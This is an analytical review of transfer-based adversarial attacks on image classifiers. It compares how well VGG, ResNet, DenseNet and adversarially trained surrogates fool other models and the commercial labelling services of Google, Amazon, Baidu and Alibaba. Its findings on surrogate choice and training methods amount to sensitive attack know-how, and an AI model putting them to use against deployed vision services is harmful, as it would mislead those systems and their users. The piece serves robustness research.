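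Wu, Zhu and colleagues also varied depth on small images, using FGSM. On handwritten digits, they used fully connected networks with up to eight hidden layers. Attacks on the eight-layer network succeeded 64.4% of the time when crafted on a network with no hidden layers, 49.4% with two and 44.8% with four. On CIFAR-10, attacks on a DenseNet succeeded 71.6% of the time when crafted on ResNet-20, 65.8% on ResNet-44 and 40.3% on ResNet-56, although the three surrogates differ in accuracy by less than two percentage points. The pattern had exceptions. For example, ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than ResNet-44 did. Wu, Zhu and colleagues advise attackers to avoid deep surrogates but say they can't fully explain the pattern.

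The advice doesn't hold for the VGGs in their own experiments. With 100-step attacks, VGG-19-BN was a slightly better surrogate than VGG-13-BN against all three targets outside the family:

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13-BN | 24.1% | 25.1% | 14.3% |
| VGG-19-BN | 27.1% | 27.6% | 16.7% |

Other studies also disagree about whether deeper networks make better surrogates. In the Skip Gradient experiments, the deepest DenseNet was the best surrogate, but *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) ranks AlexNet first for most attacks and DenseNet-201 among the worst.

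Being shallow is also not enough to make a network a good surrogate. ResNet-18 and VGG-16-BN have nearly the same number of layers, but ResNet-18 was by far the better surrogate when Wu, Zhu and colleagues attacked DenseNets.

### Four commercial services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared VGGs of four depths by attacking image-labelling services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. The researchers altered 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes with nine attacks, changing each pixel by at most about 25 levels. Because the services return several labels and may call a baseball "sports", the researchers listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the service returned none of these labels above a confidence threshold.

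Mao and colleagues then fitted a linear regression that estimates separate effects for the service, the attack and the surrogate. Adversarial examples made with VGG-16 fooled the services 7.8 percentage points more often than those made with VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. They conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth works better than both shallower and deeper ones.

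An optimum at 16 layers would be strange, with no gain from 11 layers to 13, a large gain at 16 and none at 19. A single trained copy of VGG-16 that happened to be an unusually good surrogate would produce the same pattern. The regression gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats each combination of attack and service as a separate observation, even though all the VGG-16 results come from the same trained network.

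Depth made almost no difference among ResNets on the services, where the 18-, 34- and 50-layer versions were within 0.2 points of one another. ResNet-34 was a better surrogate than the other two against a VGG-16 that Mao and colleagues ran themselves, but the statistical support was much weaker (p-values of 0.028 and 0.035).

Mao and colleagues also compared VGG-16 with ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 and found no dominant architecture. In slides about the work, they go further and say that all architectures have similar transfer rates, in contrast to Su and colleagues' result. But their regression coefficients, added up and averaged over attacks and services, give a success rate of about 22% for VGG-16, 14% for the other VGGs and 13% for ResNets that also started from ImageNet weights. The comparison is rough because the VGG and ResNet figures come from separate regressions, but it suggests that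 this VGG-16 was a good surrogate, though not that VGGs in general were.

The size of the perturbations makes any ranking here hard to interpret. In another test, Mao and colleagues changed every pixel by the full 25 levels, up or down at random, and redrew the noise until it fooled the surrogate. These images fooled the services 29% of the time on average. VGG-16's average was lower, but it includes attacks that make much smaller changes. Since noise chosen without any gradient did this well, many of the services' errors probably reflect damage to the image more than anything the surrogate has learned.

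### Accuracy and the length of training

LeNet's poor results suggest that a surrogate has to be reasonably accurate, but more accuracy doesn't always help. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, starting a ResNet from ImageNet weights raised its accuracy by about 5% but lowered its untargeted success rate by 1.8 points. However, the services returned the surrogate's own wrong label 2.0 points more often.

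Stopping training early can make a network a much better surrogate but less accurate. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved copies of five networks throughout 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. They call a copy undertrained if it was saved before the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which is when researchers normally stop training. On CIFAR-10, momentum attacks with a budget of about 13 reduced a DenseNet-121 target's accuracy to 15.9% when generated on a fully trained ResNet-18, and to 2.2% when generated on an undertrained copy.

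The effect was smaller on ImageNet. This table shows the percentage accuracy of two target models under the same attack, so lower figures mean better surrogates.

| Surrogate | GoogLeNet, fully trained surrogate | GoogLeNet, undertrained surrogate | MobileNetV2, fully trained surrogate | MobileNetV2, undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.1 | 18.3 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| SENet-18 | 28.2 | 21.9 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
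| DenseNet-121 | 30.7 | 18.2 | 21.3 | 11.3 |

Fully trained ResNet-18 leads fully trained DenseNet-121 by about six points as a surrogate on both targets, but the undertrained copies are tied. An apparent difference between architectures can therefore come from how far each network was trained past the point where it works best as a surrogate.

Miller and Vosoughi didn't test VGG. Plain VGG-16 is not undertrained in their sense, because its accuracy is low even after full training. It could still have an advantage if it loses less transferability than other networks during the later epochs. Measuring transfer from VGG-16 and ResNet-50 checkpoints saved throughout training would show whether it does.

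### Robust features or flatter minima

Benz and colleagues attribute the benefit of early stopping to networks learning robust features first. In their test, transfer from a ResNet-18 rose sharply in the first epochs and then declined gradually.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) dispute the claim that early stopping helps transfer by favouring robust features. They trained ResNet-50s on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If the claim were right, transfer from the network trained on non-robust features should keep improving as it learns more of them, while transfer from the network trained on robust features should fall. Instead, both networks transferred best partway through training and then got worse, as did a network trained on the original images.

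The non-robust dataset may not settle the question, because Benz and colleagues describe it as containing both robust and non-robust features. Gubri and colleagues found training on two purer datasets too unstable for their surrogates, but used networks trained on those datasets as targets. The same early-stopped surrogate worked best against those targets and against one trained on robust features.

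One explanation for the peak in transfer during training is the learning rate, which the CIFAR-10 schedule divided by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For each of nine targets, the best surrogate came from between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first drop. Moving that drop to a later epoch moved the peak with it, and when the rate was kept constant, transfer levelled off without a peak.

The sharpness of the training loss also fell abruptly at each drop in the learning rate, then slowly rose again. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change, whereas the smoothness of the input gradient concerns changes to the pixels. Gubri and colleagues suggest that continued training takes the network into narrow holes in the loss, where what it has learned is too specific to transfer well.

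To test this, they reduced sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which solves

> minimise over θ:  max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e)

A surrogate can be trained so that its loss stays low throughout a neighbourhood of its weights, with ρ setting the size of that neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4, the usual ρ of 0.05 gave an average attack success rate of 79.7%. Ordinary training reached 56.7% at the end and 70.5% at its best epoch. Raising ρ to 0.4 increased the average to 86.3% without early stopping, even though such a large neighbourhood makes the network less accurate on ordinary images.

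On ImageNet, early stopping raised ResNet-50's average attack success rate over ten targets only from 17.7% to 19.8%, while SAM with the large neighbourhood reached 48.7%. This is stronger evidence for flatness than the timing of the peak, because it comes from deliberately changing sharpness. However, SAM may also act through the input gradient, since it made the surrogate's gradients more similar to the target's in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' experiments.

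Neither account has been tested directly on VGG. Gubri and colleagues used VGGs only as targets, so it remains unknown whether plain VGG ends training in a flatter region than a ResNet.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training replaces training images with perturbed copies so that the network learns to resist attacks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures this way, with a small perturbation budget of 2. They used four of these networks (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and a small vision transformer) as surrogates, along with ordinarily trained versions of the same four. The attack had a budget of 16 and combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph.

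Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates worked better than those made with ordinary surrogates. They left ordinary targets with 26.6% accuracy rather than 32.9%, and adversarially trained targets with 13.2% rather than 48.1%.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found nearly the opposite for undefended targets. They ran nine attacks on 181 networks, some undefended and some with a published defence. The table gives the targets' average error rates in percent, including mistakes they make without any attack. The ranges cover three defended surrogates per dataset.

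| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Undefended | 77.4 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 20.7–28.2 | 19.4–21.3 | 29.6–32.4 | 31.8–32.7 |

The perturbation budgets probably explain much of the conflict. Awad and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by eight times as much as in training, so it could easily fool the surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues used budgets of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Their defended networks came from a benchmark that tests resistance at these same budgets, so many of their attacks must have failed on the surrogate itself.

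A third result fits this explanation. Gubri and colleagues tested a surrogate ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained against tiny perturbations, with a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. Their own attack could change every pixel by up to 4 levels, producing perturbations up to about 60 times as long. This surrogate beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on all ten ImageNet targets, with an average success rate of 49.9% against 17.7%. A little adversarial training seems to help against ordinary targets, although too much can hurt if the attack is limited to small perturbations.

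Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust surrogates when all the surrogates have defences. They ranked defended CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under direct attack, took one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each one to attack the other defended networks. The correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attacks, and they conclude that robustness matters little. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

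All of this is hard to apply to plain VGG, which is only slightly more robust than ordinary networks, and only in some tests. When an attack could change each ImageNet pixel by one level, Benz and colleagues' plain VGG-16 was less than 2% accurate, while Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained DenseNet-121 was 48.0% accurate under a similar attack. VGG-16 is therefore much closer in robustness to an ordinary network than to even a lightly defended one. Fenaux and colleagues' correlation doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only defended networks.

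Plain VGG-16 has a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10. Under an attack that changes each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.25, it kept 34.0% accuracy, compared with 9.2% for standard ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 without batch normalization kept 29.2%, so most of VGG-16's advantage comes from the lack of batch normalization.

### What comes with a downloaded network

Researchers who compare architectures using public weights also compare training procedures. PyTorch's scripts, for example, use different initial learning rates for plain VGG and VGG-BN. Gubri and colleagues' results suggest such choices can matter a great deal.

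Miller and Vosoughi's CIFAR-10 experiments show how much networks with the same architecture can differ as surrogates. Momentum attacks from their undertrained ResNet-18 reduced a GoogLeNet target's accuracy to 5.6%. Attacks from their fully trained ResNet-18 reduced it to 26.6%, and those from a ResNet-18 released by another research group to 29.1%. Three other fully trained networks were all better surrogates against the same target than the released ResNet-18. Someone who tested only those three and the released ResNet-18 would rank ResNet-18 last, although its undertrained version was the best surrogate in the study.

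The same problem affects Awad and colleagues' comparison. They downloaded their ordinary networks but trained the adversarial versions themselves, so the two groups differ in more than adversarial training. Their adversarially trained surrogates and targets also came from the same training programme, which may have helped attacks transfer between them.

Public networks also expect pixel values on different scales, which makes Petrov and Hospedales' I-FGSM results hard to trust. Awad and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a rescaling step to every TensorFlow network that lacked one. Image size is harder to equalise. When the target is Inception-v3, resizing can weaken perturbations made with VGG and ResNets, but not those made with a surrogate that has the same input size as the target.

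Even if every network were retrained with one recipe and one image size, they would still shrink their feature maps differently. VGG uses max-pooling, which sends the gradient for each 2 × 2 square only to the largest value. DenseNet mostly uses average pooling, which divides the gradient equally among the four values. ResNet mostly uses 3 × 3 convolutions that move two positions at a time. Away from the edges, each input value contributes to one, two or four positions in the output, depending on where it lies. This can imprint a regular grid on the gradient, unrelated to the photograph. A perturbation that follows such a grid might work less well on a network that shrinks its maps differently. Retraining VGG with ResNet's method of shrinking would test this without changing VGG's normalization or adding skip connections.
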